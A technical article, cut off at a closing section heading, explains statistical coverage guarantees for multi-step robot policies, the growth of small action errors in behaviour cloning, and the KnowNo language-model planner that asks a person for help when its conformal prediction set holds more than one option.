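# Error propagation and distribution shift in multi-step robot policies with learned guarantees

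## What a learned guarantee promises and how a robot's own actions can void it

A robot policy is the rule a robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. Engineers now often train policies from data instead of writing them by hand, and a trained policy comes with no indication of how often it will fail. Statistical methods can provide some of this information by deriving a bound from a sample of situations, for example that the robot will complete at least 90% of its tasks. The proof needs hardly any assumptions about the policy, but the situations the robot meets later must resemble the sample in a precise sense. This is hard to ensure in a task with many steps, because the robot's own actions partly determine which situations it meets.

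*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that plans with a language model and is told to place the bowl in the microwave. There is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot has to find a bowl, grasp it, open the door and so on. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from its starting state to the end of the task, and the horizon, T, is the number of decision steps in it. Let T be ten here. The expert is the person or program whose choices count as correct, and any other action in the same state is suboptimal, even if it does no damage.

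A robot may face a different kitchen and instruction on each run. Ren and colleagues call each combination of environment, instruction and goal a scenario, and they assume that scenarios are drawn independently from one distribution. They don't need to know this distribution if they can sample from it. A guarantee's base distribution is the distribution of scenarios or rollouts for which it has been proved.

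### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single guess with a prediction set, the set of answers that remain possible, and controls how often that set contains the right one. Statisticians speak of coverage when the set contains the right answer and of miscoverage when it does not. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, takes an already trained model and a calibration set of N further examples that played no part in the training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, break the procedure into four steps:

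1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x less well. For a choice among actions, one minus the model's confidence in the action will do.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the N calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
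4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

With N = 19 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose this score is 0.7. The robot then keeps every action to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both remain in the set, and the robot has a reason to ask which bowl the person means.

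*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof, by counting ranks, that the set contains the right action at least 90% of the time. The proof assumes that the 19 calibration scores and the score of the right action in the new kitchen are exchangeable, which means that reordering the 20 scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. It is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first 18 places, which has probability 18/20. If the engineer had used the 17th smallest score instead, coverage would have been 85%.

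Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The theory assumes only exchangeability, the weaker condition, because it also covers draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. Coverage does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model still reaches 90%, but with larger sets, which in the worst case contain every possible action. N must be at least 1/α − 1 for the required score to exist, which means at least nine examples for 90% coverage.

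### One calibration set or the average over many

The 90% in this example is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it is an average over the random draws of both the new kitchen and the 19 calibration examples. However, an engineer usually calibrates once and then runs the robot many times with the same threshold, so the coverage she gets depends on which calibration examples she happened to draw. For independent examples and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of that coverage when (N+1)(1−α) is a whole number. It is a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(N+1) and α(N+1), which for the microwave robot is Beta(18, 2). The mean is 90%, but about 42% of calibration sets yield a true coverage below 90%, and about 8% yield less than 80%. The standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√N, from about 6.5 percentage points for 19 examples to about 1.5 for 400.

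A dataset-conditional guarantee applies to the calibration set actually drawn. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of that set, coverage on new cases is at least 1−α. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of robots, states its guarantee in this form, and Ren and colleagues use it with N = 400 and δ = 0.01. The guarantee requires a stricter threshold, calibrated for a somewhat lower error rate than the one promised. Nineteen examples are too few, because even with the largest of the 19 scores as the threshold, the chance that coverage falls below 90% is 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 13.5%. Bringing this chance under 1% takes 44 examples. This stronger guarantee also needs independent examples, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone is not enough.

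Both guarantees average over the base distribution and don't apply to any one kitchen. The sets may therefore contain the right action almost always in tidy kitchens and much less often in cluttered ones. This is hard to fix when inputs vary continuously, as camera images do. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees coverage for each individual input, whatever the distribution, must return sets too large to be informative.

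### From one step to a whole run

If the robot makes ten decisions instead of one, its prediction set might have 95% coverage at each step but lower coverage over the whole run. If misses at different steps were independent, all ten sets would contain the right action in about 60% of runs (0.95^10). But nothing ensures independence. Misses may cluster in a few difficult runs, which keeps whole-run coverage near 95%, or they may spread out so that hardly any two fall in the same run. A guarantee that holds in every case comes from adding the ten 5% error rates, which is called the union bound or Bonferroni correction. It guarantees only 50% coverage over ten steps and none over 20, where the error rates add up to 100%.

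One can apply the correction in reverse, requiring 99.5% coverage at each step to get 95% for the run. This makes the prediction sets larger and raises the minimum number of calibration examples from 19 to 199. It is better to score each run by its worst step and calibrate on whole runs. Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, compared the two approaches on simulated vectors with ten components. With a correlation of 0.9 between components and a target of 80%, ten separate intervals with the correction were 33% wider than the joint ones. Steps in a robot rollout also tend to be correlated, so joint calibration should give narrower intervals there too, though how much narrower will depend on the task.

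### Why the steps of a run are not exchangeable

A deeper objection to calibrating step by step is that the robot's own actions can lead to observations missing from the calibration set. Suppose the microwave robot's calibration examples come from an expert performing the task, with the observation and the right action recorded at every step. In a new kitchen from the same distribution, the robot's first observation resembles the expert's. But then the robot picks up the metal bowl, which the expert never did. At the next step it is in front of the microwave with metal in its gripper, and the calibration set contains no such observation. The new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the sorted list, and it might land at the top every time.

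Ren and colleagues describe two difficulties: observations at successive steps depend on one another, and the robot's action at one step influences the distribution of its later observations. The union bound still holds under dependence, since adding up error rates does not require independence. The influence of actions is a worse problem, because the 95% used in the calculation may no longer hold after a suboptimal action. If the set contains both bowls and the robot simply takes one, it can take the wrong one even though the set contains the right one. From that step on, even the 50% guarantee has no basis. Policies that imitate an expert face the same problem without any calibration, because small errors lead to unfamiliar states in which they make larger errors.

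The usual remedy is to treat a whole rollout as one data point. Ren and colleagues do this, under the name sequence-level calibration, with sequences in which all earlier actions were correct. Others use rollouts of the robot's own policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the states and actions within one trajectory are not independent and identically distributed, so it gives a guarantee for whole trajectories that the policy produces under normal conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), on failure detection for two-armed robots, likewise reduces each trajectory to its largest score. Time steps within a trajectory may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable.

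### A guarantee for one policy and one distribution of starts

The trajectory intervals of Dietterich and Hostetler are a clear case of this kind of guarantee. In their opening example, a robot is about to walk across campus to fetch its owner's breakfast, and the owner wants a forecast before pressing GO. The task is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends, partly by chance, on the current state and action. The policy is fixed, the starting state comes from a distribution P0, and the robot acts for a fixed number of steps. The user picks a quantity to track, such as the reward collected so far, and the method returns a lower and an upper limit for it at every step.

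To obtain these limits, Dietterich and Hostetler divide a collection of rollouts into three parts. They use the first part to fit regressions that predict, from the starting state, a low and a high quantile of the quantity at each step. These quantiles form a provisional band. They use the second part to estimate how far rollouts typically stray outside the band at each step. For each rollout in the third part, they divide the excess at every step by the typical excess for that step and take the largest result as the score. The threshold is the same order statistic as before, and it determines how much to widen the band. A new rollout with the same policy and a start from P0 then stays inside the widened band at all steps with probability at least 1−α.

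Dietterich and Hostetler tested the conformal intervals on a simulated river network where a fixed policy is used to control tamarisk, an invasive plant, over 50 steps. The intervals reached their target coverage in all 16 combinations of sample size and error rate, while the uncorrected regressions reached it in none. In battles from the video game StarCraft 2, the basic method reached the target in only 6 of 16 combinations, but a more cautious version, which replaces the threshold with an upper confidence bound on it, did so in all 16. They advise using at least 500 trajectories.

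Such an interval predicts behaviour but does not certify success. If the breakfast robot drops the tray in a third of its runs, a correct interval has to be wide enough to allow for that. The policy's mistakes do not invalidate the guarantee, because the calibration rollouts contain the same mistakes at the same rate. An outcome can also fall outside the interval even when nothing has changed. In one tamarisk rollout, repeated attempts to remove the plants failed and the costs left the band, although the policy and simulator were the same as in calibration. The promised error rate allows for such bad luck.

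The condition on the distribution of starting states is easier to violate. In Dietterich and Hostetler's StarCraft experiments, the intervals failed significantly more often than the nominal rate in 13 of the 21 starting states where the policy's team outnumbered its opponent by ten units or more. This is compatible with the theorem, which averages over the starting distribution P0, but a user whose battles always began in such states would not get the coverage the theorem seems to offer. Changing the mix of starting states is enough to lose the guarantee, even if every state occurred in the calibration data.

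### Three sources of shift

A robot can leave its base distribution through a wrong action during a rollout, a change of policy after calibration, or a change in the world that it did not cause. The first two are forms of policy-induced shift. The literature calls a rollout's departure from the base distribution an out-of-distribution (OOD) event, but there is no single definition of it, because a distribution has no sharp border and a strange observation may just be a rare one. Each method has to choose its own criterion before anyone can ask how probable the event is.

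A wrong action causes a distribution shift when the calibration data come from an expert or only from successful runs, because the observation of the metal bowl in the gripper is then outside the base distribution. If the engineer had calibrated on rollouts of the robot's own policy, the base distribution would have included that observation at whatever frequency the policy produces it. Whether an error counts as a shift therefore depends on how the calibration data were generated, and one has to check this before comparing the guarantees of two methods.

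Calibrating on the robot's own rollouts also has a drawback, because the guarantee lapses when the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which studies controllers that an engineer improves in rounds, states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the distribution of trajectories changes. This change can be larger when other people and machines react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle near a pedestrian. A new driving policy makes the pedestrian walk differently, so the old safety radius no longer fits, and a new radius changes the driving policy again. However, the engineer knows when this kind of shift occurs and has both policies to compare.

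Changes in the world come without such notice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changing environments, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons its conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment. Even small changes can undermine a guarantee. Cauchois and colleagues built standard conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% on nine regression data sets, using 50 random splits of each. They then reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs vary most, leaving the relation between inputs and answers unchanged. Even under mild reweighting, the intervals frequently missed the 95% target, sometimes by a wide margin. They propose widening the prediction sets until coverage holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. The guarantee then holds as long as the real shift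 stays within that distance.

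## Behaviour cloning and the growth of small action errors

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a robot policy. An expert performs the task several times while a recorder stores the observation and action at every step, and a learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the action from the observation. Engineers can hold back some of the demonstrations to measure how often the policy would have chosen a suboptimal action in them. An error rate of 1% of steps measured on the expert's runs may not hold on the robot's own runs.

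Published results on the harm from small action errors in behaviour cloning range from no dependence on the horizon to exponential growth with it. These results apply to different problems. The harm depends heavily on whether the robot chooses among discrete options or sets continuous quantities such as forces and positions, and on how the physical system responds to disturbances.

### How one mistake becomes a quadratic cost

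Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the classic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps of an expert run. The cloned policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

The bound follows from looking at the first mistake in a run. If the robot and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events, they visit the same states for as long as the robot picks the expert's actions, so the robot stays inside the base distribution. Its chance of making the first mistake at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate in the states that the expert reaches at that step. After the mistake, the measured error rates no longer apply, and the extra cost could be as high as 1 at each remaining step,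 of which there are at most T. The total extra cost is then at most T times the sum of all the ε_t. Since the ε_t average ε, their sum is Tε, and the bound is T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can affect.

A robot that never recovers from a mistake incurs no cost until its first one and a cost of 1 per step from then on. With an error probability of ε = 0.01 at every step and T = 100, the probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and adding these probabilities over the 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 37. On the expert's states, the same policy makes an average of one mistake per 100 steps, for an expected cost of 1. The bound is 100 here, which is uninformative because no policy can cost more than that over 100 steps. The bound becomes useful at lower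 error rates. With ε = 0.001, the expected cost is 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the cost.

ε and T alone cannot give a better bound, because a policy may make all its mistakes at the start. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps can mean a wrong first action in 10% of runs and no other mistakes. If each of those runs incurs a cost of 1 at every step, the expected cost is 10, which equals εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Ross and Bagnell with this cost, as well as a sequence-prediction problem from Kääriäinen (2006). Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of errors fits a process in which a second mistake cancels the first. Even with this cancellation, ε = 0.01 and T = 100 give about 29 errors.

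### Expert labels on the learner's own states

Behaviour cloning measures error in the states the expert visits, so one remedy is to collect data in the states the robot visits. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In every later round, the robot runs its current policy, the expert supplies the action he would have taken in each state it visits, and the algorithm trains a new policy on all the data so far. The engineer then keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The expert may take over some of the actions in early rounds, since a poor policy leads the robot into states that later policies will never reach.

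The analysis applies to any policy with an error rate of ε on its own states. In a run where the policy acts for the first few steps and the expert for the rest, moving the handover one step later gives the policy one more action to choose, in a state it has reached itself. The cost of the run changes only if the policy's choice differs from the expert's, and then it rises by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Going from a run by the expert alone to one by the policy alone takes T such changes, which together add at most uTε.

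This bound is linear in T only if u does not grow with T, which means that the expert must be able to repair a mistake within a few steps. If the microwave robot has picked up the metal bowl and the expert would need two extra steps to exchange it, u is 2, and an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 2 to the cost. If the wrong action sets the microwave on fire, u is as large as T and the bound is εT² again, even with expert labels.

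For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the loss of the best single policy in the class on the states visited in all rounds. This loss can be higher than a cloned policy's error on the expert's states, because one policy must also fit the expert's actions in the unusual states that earlier policies reached. The theorem assumes unlimited rollouts per round and a strongly convex loss. With a few rollouts per round, their basic analysis requires on the order of u²T² rounds.

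DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training and can judge states they would never have entered themselves. ConformalDAgger updates its calibration during deployment and uses the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the expert.

### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that with a suitable loss, cloning often does not need many more demonstrations than DAgger in long tasks, although theorists had long taken the quadratic bound as a sign that it does. They use the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, summed over all steps of all demonstrations. Because probabilities multiply along a run, minimising this loss in effect fits the policy to whole runs, by selecting the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most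 probable.

The proof centres on the probability that the robot and expert disagree at least once during a run. For a deterministic expert, this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. A bound on it for the expert's runs therefore also holds for the robot's, without any factor of T. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the robot falls short of the expert by at most R times this probability, which the logarithmic loss keeps small. With n demonstrations and a class of M candidate policies that includes the expert's, the shortfall is at most 8R·ln(2M/δ)/n, with probability at least 1−δ. For a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for success, the bound is 0.15, regardless of the number of steps in the task.

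This does not contradict the quadratic bound, which uses only the error rate per step. At a given rate, wrong actions can be spread over many runs or clustered in a few, like the misses of a prediction set. Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs with a mistake directly, much as calibration on whole rollouts bounds the share of runs with a miss.

If the robot earns up to 1 at each step, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order T/n in general, even one that can question the expert during training and even if every mistake is easy to repair. DAgger's advantage thus disappears in this setting, although it can return in others:

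- The result requires steps to share parameters, as they do when a single network chooses every action. If each step has its own separate policy, ln M grows with T, cloning is back to a quadratic shortfall, and DAgger does improve on it.
- The expert's policy must belong to the class. If the best available policy still errs at some rate per step, the bound for ordinary cloning, which counts wrong actions, multiplies that rate by RT, and this is tight in general. A horizon-free bound survives only under a stricter measure of the mismatch.
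- An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy. The shortfall then falls only with the square root of n, and with rewards at every step a useful policy can take on the order of T² demonstrations.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate expert networks of the same architecture, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert. They scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total roughly constant across horizons. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and it fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. It grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex policy and the policy class therefore has to grow with the horizon.

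### Continuous actions

A policy that outputs a torque or a position almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise for functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. A learner can use n exact samples to approximate such a function to within about 1/n, yet the expected share of inputs on which it misses the true value stays at 100%. In the quadratic bound ε would then be 1, and in the argument of Foster and colleagues the first disagreement would come at the first step. Both results still hold, but they give no useful guarantee here. A useful guarantee has to account for how large the errors are and how the system responds to them.

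If a robot arm adds a new error of 1 mm at every step and the existing deviation shrinks by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 10 mm. If the deviation neither shrinks nor grows, the total reaches 50 mm after 50 steps. If the deviation grows by 10% per step, the first millimetre alone becomes 117 mm over 50 steps, and the total exceeds a metre.

Control theorists call a system stable when deviations shrink. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this condition. If two copies of the system start in different states or receive different inputs, the effect of each difference on later states decays exponentially, up to a constant factor. They assume this for the system without feedback (open-loop stability) and for the system under the expert's control (closed-loop stability). They also assume that the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and that the learner does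 not know the dynamics. These conditions would seem to make cloning safe.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a small action error on the expert's states can lead to a cost in execution that grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. They construct a family of tasks in which a learner can bring its average action error on those states below a level that tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate. In at least one of these tasks, however, the cost in execution is at least a constant times 1.05^T times that level, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 for 50 steps, 132 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers every algorithm that returns what they call a simple policy, which uses only the current state, has an average action that varies smoothly with that state, and adds either no random noise or noise with the same distribution everywhere. Smooth deterministic networks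 and smooth policies with fixed Gaussian noise both qualify. Because the restriction is on the policy and not on how it is trained, the theorem also applies to offline reinforcement learning that returns a simple policy.

### Why a stable expert does not save the learner

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has two coordinates, x and y. When the construction's adjustable parameter is 0.4, the next value of x is 1.4x + 0.6y + u in the first system and −0.9x + 0.6y + u in the second, where u is the part of the action that affects x. Both systems return to rest when no action is applied. The first does so because of how x and y influence each other.

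In the demonstrations near the resting point, x is always zero. The expert chooses u = −0.6y, which keeps x at zero in both systems, and the recorded data are identical. The learner copies this rule but must also respond in some way when x is not zero, for example by adding kx to the action. Then x changes by a factor of 1.4 + k per step in the first system and −0.9 + k in the second. Deviations shrink in the first system only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of k satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in both systems. The general proof uses a more cautious growth rate, which for this parameter is 10%, the same as for the robot arm above.

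The experts do not have this difficulty. One uses k = −1.4 and the other k = 0.9, and each removes a deviation in a single step, although either value would make the other system unstable. Their stability depends on corrections that they never had to demonstrate. The learner needs these corrections because some runs begin in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. Its small error there pushes x away from zero.

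This argument uses each assumption of the theorem. A smooth policy is almost linear near the resting point, so it must use a single value of k there. A policy that alternated between the two experts' values would bring x to zero within two steps in either system, but its action would depend on time as well as state. A learner that knew the dynamics could pick the right value.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the full construction. During ordinary cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the deviation in rollouts rose, so selecting policies by validation error would have favoured those that deviated more. Random actions kept the system closer to its course than any of the learned policies did, because the system is stable without feedback.

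These are worst cases in constructed systems, and they do not show that cloned robots usually fail this way. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the execution error of plain cloning grows at most linearly with T if the expert is stable and its states are spread out smoothly enough around its usual path. For systems that are unstable without feedback, they prove a lower bound with a factor of 2^T, provided the state has enough dimensions. This bound holds for every learner, including one that uses randomness or remembers the whole run, so changing the learning algorithm alone cannot solve the problem as long as the data come only from the expert's undisturbed runs.

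### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot policies now use action chunking, in which they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before observing again. Engineers have justified this by the need to plan ahead or to tolerate slow computation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, attribute its success to stability. In the two-system example, the deviation grows because the learned policy's reaction enlarges it at every step. With chunking, the policy reacts only once per chunk, and the system's own stability can shrink the deviation in between.

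A chunk must be long enough that the deviation is smaller at its end than at its start. As a rough example, suppose the learned reaction can triple a deviation, and each step without feedback then reduces it by 10%. After ten steps the deviation is still slightly larger than at the start, since 3 × 0.9^10 is about 1.05, but after eleven it is smaller. If the reaction multiplied deviations by six, the chunk would need eighteen steps. The required length grows only with the logarithm of this factor, and Zhang and colleagues find the same logarithmic dependence in the general case.

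Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds the squared distance between the robot's trajectory and the expert's, capped at 1 for each step and summed over all steps. For long enough chunks, this sum is at most a constant times the squared action error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. The theorem requires that the real system be open-loop stable and that the policies not react too sharply to small changes of state. The predicted sequences must also be ones that some policy would produce in a simulated system that is stable under that policy. The simulated system may differ from the real one. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to make a trained network satisfy this last condition.

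Predicting a long sequence of actions but executing only the first does not protect against error growth, because the policy still reacts at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task from the robomimic benchmark. They trained networks on 100 expert runs to predict sequences of different lengths, then varied how many of the predicted actions the robot executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while prediction length had only a slight effect. The robot had access to the full state, so the benefit cannot have come from compensating for missing observations. Simchowitz and colleagues had already tried chunks of four and eight actions on the example they constructed, and found that errors did not grow exponentially.

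Whether a robot arm meets the stability condition depends partly on its control interface. If the policy commands gripper positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, the combined system that the policy controls tends to be stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance. The policy does not respond to new observations while a chunk is running, so errors have time to grow if the system is unstable.

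The first lower bound does not apply to chunked policies. They are not simple in the required sense because most of their actions depend on an earlier state, not the current one. The 2^T bound for unstable systems still applies because it also covers policies with memory.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues study a simple method that adds random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. In the two-system example, the noise would move x away from zero, and the next recorded action would show whether the right reaction is k = −1.4 or k = 0.9.

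The noise does not need to explore every direction, because it enters the system through the actions, just as a cloned policy's mistakes do. It therefore pushes the state furthest in the directions where mistakes would have the greatest effect, and errors build up slowly in the directions it barely excites. Control theory usually imposes a stronger requirement when the aim is to identify a whole system.

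The theorem assumes a data set in which half the runs are disturbed by noise of size σ and half are clean. The squared deviation is then at most a constant times T/σ² times the action error on this mixture. The expert must be stable in closed loop, but the system need not be stable without feedback. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must be smooth. The bound improves as the noise grows, up to a limit that depends on the smoothness. Under mild further conditions on how the errors are distributed, T and σ affect only a second-order term that becomes negligible with enough data.

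Both details of the recipe matter. If all runs are disturbed, they drift away from the expert's normal path, and Zhang and colleagues construct a case where this very likely leaves an error of order σ⁴ even with perfect labels. In their HalfCheetah test of the labels at σ = 1, which shifts each of the six action components by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones improved performance. At σ = 0.5, the share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

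With strong enough noise, cloning performed about as well as DAgger in the same environment, although the expert gave all the demonstrations in advance and never saw a rollout of the learned policy. On Humanoid, a simulated body that is harder to control, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because its early policies produced poor rollouts to label. But adding random disturbances may be unacceptable in delicate manipulation, and some controllers are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply.

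This result is consistent with the 2^T bound, which assumes demonstrations from the expert's undisturbed runs. Noise widens the base distribution to include small deviations and the expert's response to them. DAgger also widens it, by running the robot and collecting the deviations it makes.

Neither theorem gives the engineer a failure rate for her robot. Their constants depend on the stability and smoothness of a system whose dynamics she does not know, and she cannot convert a measured action error of 1%, even on disturbed demonstrations, into a probability of completing the task. To get that probability, she has to calibrate on complete runs, as the runtime detectors for cloned policies do with successful rollouts.

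## KnowNo, a planner calibrated on sequences of correct actions

Calibrating on complete runs is easier if the robot chooses from a short list of actions and can ask a person when it is unsure. Ren and colleagues built such a planner, KnowNo, named for "know when you don't know". A language model proposes possible next actions, conformal prediction keeps a subset of them, and the robot acts on its own only if exactly one remains. The calibration data contain no wrong actions, so the first wrong action in a real run takes the robot out of the base distribution, but the guarantee on task success still holds for tasks of many steps.

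### From five options to a question

The language model receives a prompt with the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenarios, and writes four different next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and has the model answer with a single letter. The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidences. Ren and colleagues also tried using the probabilities of the written-out actions, which depend heavily on sentence length. In simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "put a few blocks in the green bowl", the robot asked for help in 79% of cases when the confidences came from letters and in every case when they came from sentences.

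If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the correct option or halts the robot if the set does not contain it. If the person picks "not listed", they supply the action. In a one-step task the robot therefore fails only when the set misses the correct option, so the coverage guarantee is also a guarantee on task success. A halt is usually harmless, but if the set contains a single wrong option, the robot acts on it without asking. The guarantee limits only the combined rate of these two failures.

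### One threshold for the whole sequence

In a task of T steps, each calibration point is a sequence. The engineer draws a scenario, lets the model propose options in the first context x⁰, marks the correct option y⁰, has it carried out and continues from the context that results. After T steps she has the contexts x⁰, …, xᵀ⁻¹ and the correct options y⁰, …, yᵀ⁻¹, and only correct actions have led to each context. Let f(xᵗ, y) be the model's confidence in option y in context xᵗ. The confidence of the whole sequence is the lowest confidence in a correct option at any step:

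F = min over t of f(xᵗ, yᵗ)

If the model assigns the correct options confidences of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.8 in a three-step task, F is 0.55, the lowest of the three. The nonconformity score is 1 − F, and the threshold q is the usual order statistic of the N calibration scores.

For a new scenario, the whole-sequence set consists of all sequences of T options whose F is at least 1 − q. Calibration and test sequences are independent draws from one distribution, so this set contains the correct sequence with probability at least 1 − α. The robot cannot compute this set in advance because it does not know the later contexts. Instead, at each step it forms a set of the options with f(xᵗ, y) ≥ 1 − q, using the same q throughout. Ren and colleagues call this causal reconstruction because it uses only present and past information.

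The two constructions agree because the minimum of several numbers is at least 1 − q exactly when all of them are. A sequence therefore belongs to the whole-sequence set if and only if each of its options belongs to the set for its step. Five options at each of ten steps give nearly ten million possible sequences, but the robot never has to compare more than five options at a time.

This would not work if the score were the product of the confidences, which is the natural estimate of a sequence's probability when the model's errors at different steps are independent. With a threshold on the product, whether an option qualifies at the first step would depend on confidences at steps the robot has not reached.

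Using the minimum also weakens Ren and colleagues' claim that KnowNo has the smallest average set size of any method with the same coverage if the confidences are true conditional probabilities. The theorem requires the true probability of the whole sequence, which the minimum usually isn't. For example, two independent steps with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.45, but their minimum, F, is 0.5. The coverage guarantee doesn't require F to be the true probability.

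### Why a wrong action does not void the guarantee

Ren and colleagues extend the coverage guarantee to real runs, in which the robot may act wrongly, by treating separately the cases that can arise at each step. The argument can be explained by comparing two runs of the same scenario. In the real run, the robot uses KnowNo and a person answers its questions. In the imaginary run, someone carries out the correct action at every step. The same chance events occur in both runs, and the model proposes the same options whenever the context is the same.

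Both runs start in the same context. If the set there contains the correct option, the real robot carries it out, either because it is the only option or because the person picks it from several. The next context is then also the same in both runs, and the same argument applies there. The runs can separate only at a step where the set misses the correct option. Since the contexts have been identical up to that point, the imaginary run has the same set at that step, so the whole-sequence set does not contain the correct sequence. This happens in at most a fraction α of scenarios. In all others, the real robot performs only correct actions and completes the task.

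Misses after the first wrong action cannot lower the guaranteed success rate, because that action has already made the run a failure. Foster and colleagues also follow two runs up to their first disagreement when they analyse behaviour cloning, where the chance of a disagreement depends on the amount of data and the class of policies. With KnowNo, the engineer chooses the chance of a mistake, and a person helps where the model falls short.

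The bound is conservative because a robot may recover from a wrong action and still complete the task. It also weights all failures equally, so misplacing a spoon counts as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. RCIP, a later method, extends the calibration to other risks and formally defines the departure from the calibrated distribution.

The argument requires only a correct answer at each step, so it also applies outside robotics. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses the construction to translate instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. Each of its calibration prompts contains the correct answers to all earlier steps.

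### What a long task costs

The number of steps does not appear in the guarantee, but it affects the confidence threshold. If misses at different steps are independent, a ten-step task with a target of 85% needs coverage of about 98.4% at each step, because 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 0.85. Higher coverage at each step requires a lower threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger.

Suppose the model's confidence in the correct option is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A one-step task then needs a threshold of 0.15 and a ten-step task one of 0.016. If the five options have confidences of 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the robot acts alone in the short task but asks the person to choose among four options in the long one. The increase in options is smaller if misses cluster in a few runs.

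Questions also accumulate over a run. If a robot has an independent 10% chance of asking at each step, it asks at least once in 65% of ten-step runs. In a very long task, the threshold may fall so low that the robot asks at every step. The guarantee would still hold, but the person would be making all the decisions. Improving the model's confidences can reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same worst-step score and fine-tunes the planner to make its prediction sets smaller.

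### The sorting test

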